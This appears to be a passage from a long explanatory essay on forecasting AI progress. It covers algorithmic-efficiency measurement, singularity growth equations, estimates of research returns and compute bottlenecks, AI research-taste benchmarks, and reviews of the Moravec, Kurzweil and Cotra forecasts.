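The small scale of those experiments may explain their low result, because some improvements grow with the size of the training run. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a larger advantage over the older LSTM design as compute increases, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts that advantage at 10 to 50 times at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a method saves 10% of the effort at 10²⁰ FLOP and is equivalent to four times the compute at 10²⁵ FLOP.

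A method's efficiency gain therefore depends on the scale at which it is measured. In Davidson's example, a laboratory that tested the method only on small models would dismiss it, while one that used it for a very large training run would record a fourfold gain. That gain depends on the growth in compute as much as on the method. Defenders of the compute curve can fairly credit compute with some of the progress attributed to algorithms in these tables.

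*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a product of investment in compute, and notes that compute and METR's time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. From these premises it derives that growth in the horizon must be proportional to growth in compute, so a slowdown in compute would slow AI progress too. This conclusion assumes that better algorithms come from more compute. That assumption can't be tested on six years in which compute and the horizon both grew steadily, because a steady stream of human ideas would have produced the same trends.

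Forecasters often combine hardware and algorithms in one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. If a model uses 10²⁵ FLOP and its methods are 100 times as efficient as those of 2020, its effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount a developer with 2020 methods would have needed to match it. This measure is useful for comparing existing methods. But nobody has trained the 2020 equivalents of the most capable models, so forecasters estimate their effective compute by extending an old scaling law far beyond its data. The old methods might never have produced some abilities, however much compute they used.

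Effective compute becomes a circular measure when the efficiency gain is estimated from the same test scores it is supposed to explain. If a new model scores higher than expected, an analyst raises the estimate of its efficiency, which raises its effective compute and moves its point back onto the line. If it scores lower than expected, the estimate falls and the point still lands on the line. No test score could then show that the chart is wrong.

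To avoid this, a forecaster has to estimate the efficiency gain without using the result. A laboratory can train old and new methods side by side at several sizes, extrapolate the difference to the size of its next model, and publish a predicted score before training begins. Davidson thinks companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, so they probably have much of the necessary data, and he asks them to publish it.

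## Can steady growth turn into a singularity?

In every trend described so far, people did most of the work of improving computers and AI. The fourth step of the argument is that better machines help design better machines, and eventually do it alone. This loop could produce steady growth, or doublings that come faster and faster. The outcome depends on how much each improvement speeds up research compared with how much harder the next one is to find.

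### Kurzweil's feedback equations

The feedback that the first section outlined appears as a set of equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. W is the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, dW/dt is the rate at which it grows, V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and c₁ and c₂ are constants:

V = c₁ × W

dW/dt = c₂ × V

Together they give dW/dt = c₁c₂ × W, which is exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds the resources that society devotes to computing, N = c₃ × e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N × V, which gives the double exponential:

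W = W₀ × exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t))

The acceleration therefore comes from growing budgets, outside the loop. If N levels off, the growth rate stops rising as well.

Kurzweil also derives the double exponential in a way that doesn't need growing budgets. He supposes that a network with n users is worth n × log n, because each user gains a little whenever the network grows. By analogy, he adds a term W × log W to the growth of knowledge. He infers this term from the computing data, where the evidence for acceleration is weak.

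A slightly stronger feedback changes the outcome completely. If dW/dt = W^a and a is greater than 1, the solution has the form

W = W₀ / (T − t)^(1/(a − 1))

and W becomes infinite at time T. Kurzweil's objection that matter and energy are finite rules out infinite knowledge, but not a long stretch of hyperbolic growth that ends when resources run short. He also argues that the data fit a double exponential, but those data come from a century in which human engineers designed the machines.

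### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Writing a as 1 + k makes the threshold easier to see:

dW/dt = W^(1+k)

Growing from W to 2W takes (1 − 2^(−k)) / (k × W^k), so each doubling takes 2^(−k) times as long as the one before. With k = 0.2, that factor is 0.87. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 0.87 years, the third takes 0.76, and infinitely many doublings take 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years. With k = −0.2, the factor is 1.15, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the last and W never becomes infinite.

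The table assumes a first doubling of one year.

| k | Each doubling compared with the last | Years for 10 doublings | Years for 20 doublings | Years for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half as long | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| 0.05 | 3% shorter | 8.6 | 14.7 | 29 |
| 0 | The same | 10 | 20 | No end |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 20 | 101 | No end |

The sign of k determines whether the formula has a singularity, but its size matters as much to people living through the growth. With k = 0.05, a thousandfold increase takes 8.6 years instead of 10, which would be hard to tell from an exponential. With k = −0.2, the same increase still happens within about 20 years. Published scenarios have much stronger feedback than k = 0.05. The version of *AI 2027* in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last has a k of about 0.15. In a model by the philosopher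 Nick Bostrom that Thorstad describes, k is nearly 0.8, and intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

### Why past growth barely constrains k

Economists who study research often use an equation of this form, which leaves out a constant:

dW/dt = R^λ × W^(1−β)

Here W can stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI software gets out of a given computer, and R for research effort. λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves.

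While people do the research, R depends on hiring. If R grows at a steady rate, W settles into exponential growth for any positive λ and β, at λ/β times the growth rate of R. Economists call λ/β the returns to research, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

If AI takes over the research and the stock of computers stays fixed, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run, so R grows in proportion to W. The equation then becomes dW/dt = W^(1+λ−β), and k equals λ − β. If parallel research wastes no effort, so that λ is 1, then k = 1 − 1/r.

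Suppose software efficiency has doubled every year for a decade. The following table shows what would happen after automation for three histories of hiring.

| Research effort doubled every | r | k after automation | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0.83 | −0.2 | Doublings get longer |
| 12 months | 1 | 0 | Steady exponential growth |
| 15 months | 1.25 | 0.2 | Singularity after 7.7 times the first doubling |

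The chart of software efficiency is the same straight line in all three cases, so nobody can tell from the line alone whether growth will speed up once machines do the research. A forecaster also needs a record of the research effort behind the gains, and has to assume that λ and β will be the same for machines as for people.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argues more broadly against extrapolating from the past. Farming, science and computers all gave people more to work with, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge their brain or speed up its neurons. An AI could use its gains to get more and faster hardware and better algorithms for its own thinking. Yudkowsky calls the resulting improvement "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and compares it to a nuclear reactor. In the first reactor, in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006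 new ones, and the total doubled every two minutes. If the average had been just below one, the reaction would have leveled off.

The comparison shows why a small difference near a threshold can matter so much, but not which side of the threshold AI is on. On that question, Yudkowsky uses evidence from evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that brains did not become drastically harder to improve. It is indirect evidence about engineers improving software, and Yudkowsky presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

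Hutter finds the argument of Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, the most compelling case for a singularity. In this argument, computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Once AI systems take over, the first doubling still takes two years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The doubling times keep halving, so they add up to four years in total, as they do whenever k = 1. The argument assumes that every part of the research speeds up with the computers and that each doubling takes no more work than the last, and critics dispute both assumptions.

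### Exponential growth is not an explosion

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, argued on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy that exponential growth doesn't imply an explosion. A savings account that pays 1% grows exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich. Computing power has grown about ten-billion-fold, but the effect on society has been gradual, because each doubling does less for things people care about, such as health.

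Felten's main evidence is computer chess, where ratings rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, an AI would improve at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. After time T, its intelligence would be roughly T × log T, which grows only slightly faster than a straight line.

Felten's argument is a good one against expecting an explosion from exponential growth alone. It is weaker against a k above zero, because Felten had already set aside all faster-than-exponential growth on the grounds that growth rates can't become infinite. But growth can be faster than exponential for years and still stop at a finite level. The chess example also depends on the choice of scale, as explained in the previous section.

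In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) raises the same problem of scale for intelligence in general. But switching to a logarithm doesn't remove a strict singularity, because if W becomes infinite in a certain year, so does its logarithm.

Walsh also argues that speed isn't intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Hutter likewise distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. But Solomonoff's loop requires only speed, provided the machines can already do research. A team of researchers who thought a thousand times faster would do a thousand years of thinking in a year, even if none of them became cleverer.

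Another of Walsh's arguments has held up less well. He observed in 2016 that being good at a task differs from being good at learning, and that people had made all the improvements to deep learning. By 2025 an AI system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, had found changes that cut the time needed to train a language model, though by only 1%.

### Harder ideas and slow steps

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. In chip design, research productivity fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, so keeping Moore's law going took 18 times the effort. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with machines doesn't remove this difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

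An 18-fold fall would delay the singularity in Solomonoff's loop but not prevent it. The fall is spread over 43 years, or about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 14% more work than the one before. In Solomonoff's loop the researchers' speed doubles each time, so each doubling still takes only 57% as long as the last, and the singularity arrives after 4.7 years instead of four. To prevent it, the work per doubling would have to double each time.

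Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is a stronger objection. If nine tenths of a process speeds up without limit and one tenth doesn't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Suppose one tenth of each two-year cycle consists of building factories and testing chips, which machines can't speed up. Every doubling then takes at least 2.4 months, so growth can be no faster than an exponential with five doublings a year, or 32-fold annual growth. Such a bottleneck would rule out a singularity in the strict sense but could still allow one in the loose sense.

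Walsh gives an example in which diminishing returns impose a ceiling. If each generation of AI improves by half as much as the last, its intelligence can never more than double. But gains can also shrink while their total keeps growing without limit, as they do with k = −0.2. To forecast a ceiling, a critic has to show how quickly the gains shrink.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued against diminishing returns, claiming that a more intelligent designer builds a proportionately more intelligent machine. He cited the large difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could have designed. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement.

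On the other side, Hutter cites Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began and every 15 years since the industrial revolution. These jumps show that a new way of producing things can greatly raise the growth rate, but neither led to a singularity, and they are no reason to expect a third jump at any particular date. Physical limits would eventually end any such growth, though Hutter thinks computers are so far from those limits that the change before then would still be vast.

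### Problems that outgrow computers

For some problems, the computing required rises much faster than the size of the problem. For example, the known exact methods for finding the shortest route through a list of cities take exponentially longer, in the worst case, as the list grows. Walsh notes that even exponential growth in computing helps little with such problems.

The writer Ramez Naam applied this to AI itself. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, he argued, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure comes from the square root of 2, which is about 70% of 2. But it conflicts with the rest of his example, in which a team of intelligence 1 had already built an AI of intelligence 2, a job of difficulty 4. An AI twice as able as the team could manage a job of difficulty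 8, and so design a successor with an intelligence of about 2.8.

Repeating that step gives 3.4, then 3.7, and intelligence levels off at 4. It levels off because every generation starts from scratch and does a fixed amount of work. If each generation builds on the last instead, square-law difficulty gives linear growth, equivalent to k = −1. Naam is therefore right that square-law difficulty prevents a runaway, but he doesn't show that the difficulty of designing AI follows a square law.

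The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the theorems mostly concern exact answers to the worst cases, which people rarely need. For example, programmers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Chess and Go are also hard in the formal sense, yet machines beat every human at both. Two systems can face the same steep rise in difficulty while one has far better software and a million times the hardware. A small advantage in each decision can also add up to a large one over time.

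These replies weaken the claim that complexity keeps AI near human level. They don't show that k is above zero, because even if a machine outperformed every person, each further improvement could still come more slowly than the last.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers have tried to measure r directly by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. They mostly want to know whether AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computers, which is called a "software intelligence explosion".

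Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an influential case that it is in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They judged that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, faster than research effort grows, which would put r above 1. In a second Forethought report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They expect the explosion to fizzle out eventually.

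Other researchers found lower or less certain returns. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research effort by the number of published papers. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these results with a new estimate based mainly on the decline in computing needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance.

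| Source | Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, first report | Several kinds | Not given | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought, second report | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

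If λ is 1, the central estimates correspond to values of k from −0.2 to 0.47. At the low end there is no singularity, and at the high end all the doublings together take 3.6 times as long as the first. Erdil and colleagues found returns not far below 1 for chess, which Felten used as his example of steeply diminishing returns. Their result differs because they measured the efficiency of chess software instead of its rating. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence from such studies as compatible with hyperbolic growth but not conclusive.

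The measures of effort are poor. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which owe much to work on computer vision. Counting only the staff and computers of AI companies misses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate of r.

The equation may also fail when research effort grows by orders of magnitude within a few years. It puts no firm limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. It also treats many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Ho and Whitfill doubt that infinite copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would have much effect on the world.

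Tadepalli deals with this last problem by separating two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. An explosion needs both, because if only efficiency rises, the tasks that only people can do slow the research down, and if only capability rises, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

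To measure capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both above the threshold of 1. In 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this share isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen. The share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Estimates of efficiency progress differ by more than a factor of ten, as described in the previous section.

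### Can thinking replace experiments?

Tadepalli's model includes the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing they need for experiments. Many skeptics think a shortage of computing for experiments would stall the loop. A million AI researchers could propose ideas quickly, but they would have to share the same chips to test them.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research budgets on compute and one third on staff. In a standard economic formula, research effort is then proportional to compute^(2/3) × labor^(1/3). If compute is fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26%. The exponent of 1/3 on labor divides every estimate of r by three, so even the 1.89 for language models falls to 0.63.

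In this formula, unlimited thinking can still produce unlimited progress. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a stricter one, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 30 times. That cap rules out a singularity in the strict sense, but research that now takes a year could still be done in about 12 days.

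The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. On that basis, the estimated elasticity is 2.58, which makes an intelligence explosion plausible.

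They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. Because those models grew quickly, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate dropped to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

Both results come from the same small dataset of 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. In the second calculation, this makes the number of frontier-sized experiments a constant. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

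Much therefore depends on whether researchers can test ideas on small models. Forethought argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. Whitfill and Wu observe that this doesn't help if experiments have to grow with frontier models, because better algorithms also increase those models' effective size. The transformer's growing advantage at large scale supports the skeptics. Another obstacle is that each new generation of AI can take months to train. Forethought expects developers to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs.

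Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle the question, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. These experiments would still leave uncertainty about frontier models, because few organizations can afford tests at that scale.

### How well models choose experiments

Better judgment about which experiments to run would also relieve a shortage of compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this judgment on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

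Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37). At that ratio, a model needs about 17 hours to match a score that took the expert 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0).

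The models reached good solutions much sooner, but the quality of their final results didn't improve any faster than before. Measured by the score after all 40 hours, progress continued at one doubling every 14.6 months throughout. The models also produced no fundamentally new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the submitted solutions, and it labeled most as adjustments or combinations of published methods and none as containing an invented component. It found no invented component in the human experts' submissions either.

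The tasks also suit machines better than much real research does, because each has a clear score that a program can calculate quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Unlike the best human experts, the models rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was just noise.

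Two other tests of AI judgment gave less favorable results. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other human researchers. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models propose and rank 415 experiments based on recent papers. The models' top-ranked experiments beat a random pick, but Kanke couldn't show that they beat the experiment the model had written down first. TasteVal lets a model learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, which may explain why models do better there.

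Jaffe and Sherburn applied their trend to the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model whose developers include people who wrote *AI 2027*. Replacing the model's own assumption with their figure raises the share of simulations in which better research judgment alone leads to ever-faster doublings from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent pace continues, that it holds for research on thousands of chips, and that models improve equally fast at choosing which problems to work on, a skill TasteVal doesn't test. Thorstad's objection to Chalmers applies here too, since ten months of rapid improvement can't show that it will last.

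Jaffe and Sherburn based a second calculation on the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who had concluded that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening. In that model, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index has to raise research effort by about 17% for the feedback to sustain itself, and the estimated effect was about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues had left out research judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn's trend adds a gain of about 16% per point in the effective amount of experimental compute. If AI ran the whole laboratory, that would be enough to sustain the feedback under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible.

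But if human researchers still do part of the work and receive a third of research spending, the loop sustains itself only under the more favorable half of those assumptions. Once experiments take more than about 30% of spending, it doesn't sustain itself under any of them. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies already spend 59% to 75% of their research money on compute. If more than half of that pays for experiments, the companies are at or above the limit.

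## What must be shown before a trend predicts near-term transformative AI?

Moravec's last forecast put cheap human-level machines in the 2020s, and Kurzweil expects a computer to pass for a person in conversation by 2029. Neither deadline has arrived, but AI has advanced enough to compare its progress with these forecasts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions some recent results. AI agents at OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Other systems translated Bun, a software project with about 500,000 lines of code, into a new programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

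AI does worse on tasks whose answers are hard to check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents wrote in an open-ended test. Whether the forecasts have already come true therefore depends on which tasks count as "human-level". Kurzweil at least bet on a specific test, the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

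### How the sceptics did

In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), took Kurzweil's hardware forecast seriously and saw no sign of a slowdown. Many of his readers disagreed. One expected Moore's law to end soon, because transistors would otherwise have to be smaller than a silicon atom by around 2020. Another noted that personal computers had become several orders of magnitude faster since the late 1980s, yet usable speech recognition was still far off.

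In his review of Kurzweil's book a week later, Quiggin reported that the industry's plans covered perhaps another hundredfold gain. By Kurzweil's count, a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, and phones now routinely transcribe speech. Quiggin (2026) reposted the review as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle that puts superhuman AI 20 years away, "like fusion power".

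*The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves, is the best-known reply to Kurzweil. Allen and Greaves argued that the mind gets harder to understand the more scientists learn about it. They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

AI Impacts traces this disagreement to how quickly scientists come to understand the brain. Kurzweil argued that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, that databases of scans were growing about as fast, and that researchers soon turned the data into working models. He concluded that the software of intelligence would be ready by the end of the 2020s. Allen was closer to the truth about neuroscience, but developers later built capable AI by training networks to predict text, without the understanding of the brain that Kurzweil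 expected to supply the software. Kurzweil's date may therefore still prove right, even though he was wrong about where the software would come from and his hardware formula had fallen behind.

### Right dates and wrong premises

How much a correct date supports a theory depends partly on the other dates its author proposed. If a sound theory lands within five years of the truth half the time, and a plausible guess does so one time in five, a hit raises the odds that the theory is sound by a factor of 2.5, and a miss lowers them by a factor of 1.6. Besides the 2020s, Moravec at various times named 1984, 2000 and, for a supercomputer in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, about 2010. If the 2020s turn out to be right, one hit and three misses multiply the odds by about 0.6, making the theory slightly less likely to be sound. The forecasts weren't independent, since they share most of their reasoning,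 but counting only the last one would be choosing the data after seeing the result.

The failed prediction for 2010 is the most informative, because the hardware did arrive. When he made it, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. By 2010 the fastest supercomputers were more than a hundred times faster, but human-level AI did not follow.

Several explanations can account for rapid AI progress in the 2020s. They differ over what else should have happened.

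| What drives progress | What else it predicts | The record so far |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's worth of computing for $1,000 | Human-level AI arrives on cheap machines | The leading models run in expensive data centers |
| Spending on large computers | The biggest training runs give the best models | Broadly true, but some 2026 Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Better methods | The same computing achieves more each year | True, though developers need much computing to find the methods |
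| Nothing in particular | Among many forecasts, a few come out right by luck | Forecasts of human-level AI have ranged over more than a century |

The record fits a mixture of spending and methods better than it fits Moravec's $1,000 computer.

### What a forecaster has to supply

To get from a computing curve to a date for transformative AI, a forecaster needs seven more things:

1. A target that describes what AI does or causes. "As many operations per second as a brain" describes a machine, not its effects.
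2. A causal path from computing to the target, including what data and methods contribute. It should explain why AI stayed weak in periods when computing was plentiful.
3. Reasons for each input to keep growing. Money, chips, electricity and training data have separate limits. Governments could also slow growth deliberately, since chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide.
4. A spread of dates that covers the rival growth formulas and brain estimates.
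5. A test on past data, in which the method predicts later years from what people knew earlier.
6. Direct evidence from tasks, which can expose a mistake years before the forecast date.
7. An estimate of how long people and organizations will take to adopt a system that works.

A forecast can pass on most of these and still be decades off, as the most careful attempt so far demonstrated.

### Cotra's biological anchors

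Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report in 2020 estimating when someone could afford to train transformative AI. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about the report, she defines transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25, growing about 32% a year instead of 2.8%.

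Cotra estimated the model's four inputs: how much training compute transformative AI would need with the methods of 2020, how fast better methods would reduce that amount, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much developers would be willing to spend. Transformative AI becomes affordable when a developer can buy as much compute as training requires.

She estimated the requirement by taking a weighted average of several comparisons with biology, or "anchors". Ahuja and Schmidt count six of them in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*. The most demanding is the total computation in every animal brain over the whole of evolution, more than 10⁴⁰ operations. The most important ones are estimates of how much training a neural network would need if it ran at about the brain's speed.

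The computation needed for training depends on the "horizon", which is how long the network must act before its performance can be measured. Suppose a network uses 10¹⁵ operations per second and learns from 10¹³ examples. Training takes about 10²⁸ operations if each example lasts one second, and about 10³³ if each lasts a day. Nobody knew which horizon was right, so Cotra included horizons from about a second to years.

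She also published more cautious and bolder versions of the forecast, which *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* tabulates:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Median date | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Cotra's report covers most of the list above, including a defined target, a causal path and a wide spread of dates. It leaves out adoption, because it forecasts the year when training becomes affordable. Building the system, deploying it and seeing growth accelerate would all come later.

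### Where the forecast went wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed the model in 2026 and found that its exotic parts had held up well, but its forecast of the growth rate had not. Cotra, and a 2023 update of her model by Tom Davidson, expected effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) to grow 3.6 times a year. In a later comparison using Epoch AI's data, John Crox put the actual rate at 10.7 times a year. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

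Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year and Crox at 200%. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on the other three. Her main source covered programs that label images. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers cut the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy 44-fold, halving it about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for a goal that nobody has reached and may have to solve several separate problems first.

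Astral Codex Ten puts the gap between the models of 2020 and the target at about twelve orders of magnitude. The table divides that gap by three constant growth rates to show the size of the mistake in years.

| Assumption about methods | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow 10¹²-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 30% a year | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Her source's halving every 16 months | 4.7 times | 18 |
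| Crox's figures, including faster growth in compute | 10.7 times | 12 |

Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she did not expect spending to keep rising so fast. The choice of horizon matters little by comparison. Moving from one-second to one-day examples multiplies the required training compute by 86,400, which adds nine years at her growth rate and less than five at Crox's.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, the predicted date moved to 2030. Astral Codex Ten argues that this vindicates the method, since correcting a couple of inputs gives a date that many forecasters now find plausible. But agreement with those forecasters is a weak test, because they rely on the same data. It is also less certain than the review suggests how much progress came from hardware and how much from better algorithms. The review credits AI progress since 2020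 mainly to giant data centers, while Kaplan, who has seen Anthropic's figures, says that algorithmic progress dominated.

The forecast's stated uncertainty was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the median date in a typical forecast today. While the forecast was still current, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had traced this narrowness to the model's use of single values for the rates at which computing gets cheaper and methods improve. Trying several anchors made the forecast look cautious, but the rates that mattered more stayed fixed.

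In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance that it would arrive by 2030. One reason was that she came to think a less capable system would be enough. She had originally imagined one that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, since the resulting systems could then help automate the rest.

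In another update, Cotra counted DeepMind's Chinchilla result as a reason to expect transformative AI *later*, even though it showed developers how to get a better model from the same compute by training a smaller one on more text. Her method fixes the size of the network by comparison with the brain, so a rule that calls for more text per parameter increases the compute needed for training. A critic replied that developers could still use the old recipe, so a better one can only bring AI closer. Both inferences are valid, given their premises. The result implies a later date if the network must be as large as a brain, and an earlier one if it only has to reach a certain level of performance.

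### Does the brain's computing power bear on the date?

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the brain comparison should play no part in the forecast. He made the case through an invented conversation with Moravec, set in 1988. In it, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first, and without knowing the other two, his date is worthless however good the graph is.

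Yudkowsky added that the same reasoning could be applied to energy. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. They also use computation differently, and comparing them by computation seems reasonable only because we know less about that difference.

The dialogue's Moravec character reasonably answers that evolution, a blind process, produced a mind with that much computing, so competent engineers should not need more than a hundred times as much. Yudkowsky replies that, by that reasoning, supercomputers should already match spiders in vision and agility.

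The failure of the 2010 forecast supports Yudkowsky, though his own record is no better. In 1999, as a teenager, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity. His objection is weaker against Cotra than against Moravec, because her model includes a term for growing knowledge. He doubted that such a term could capture a paradigm shift, like the one between 1900, when nobody could build an airplane, and 1920, when many people could. As Astral Codex Ten observes, no comparable shift had occurred by early 2026, and progress stayed surprisingly measurable. But Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was probably too late. He reasoned that if existing methods needed until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first.

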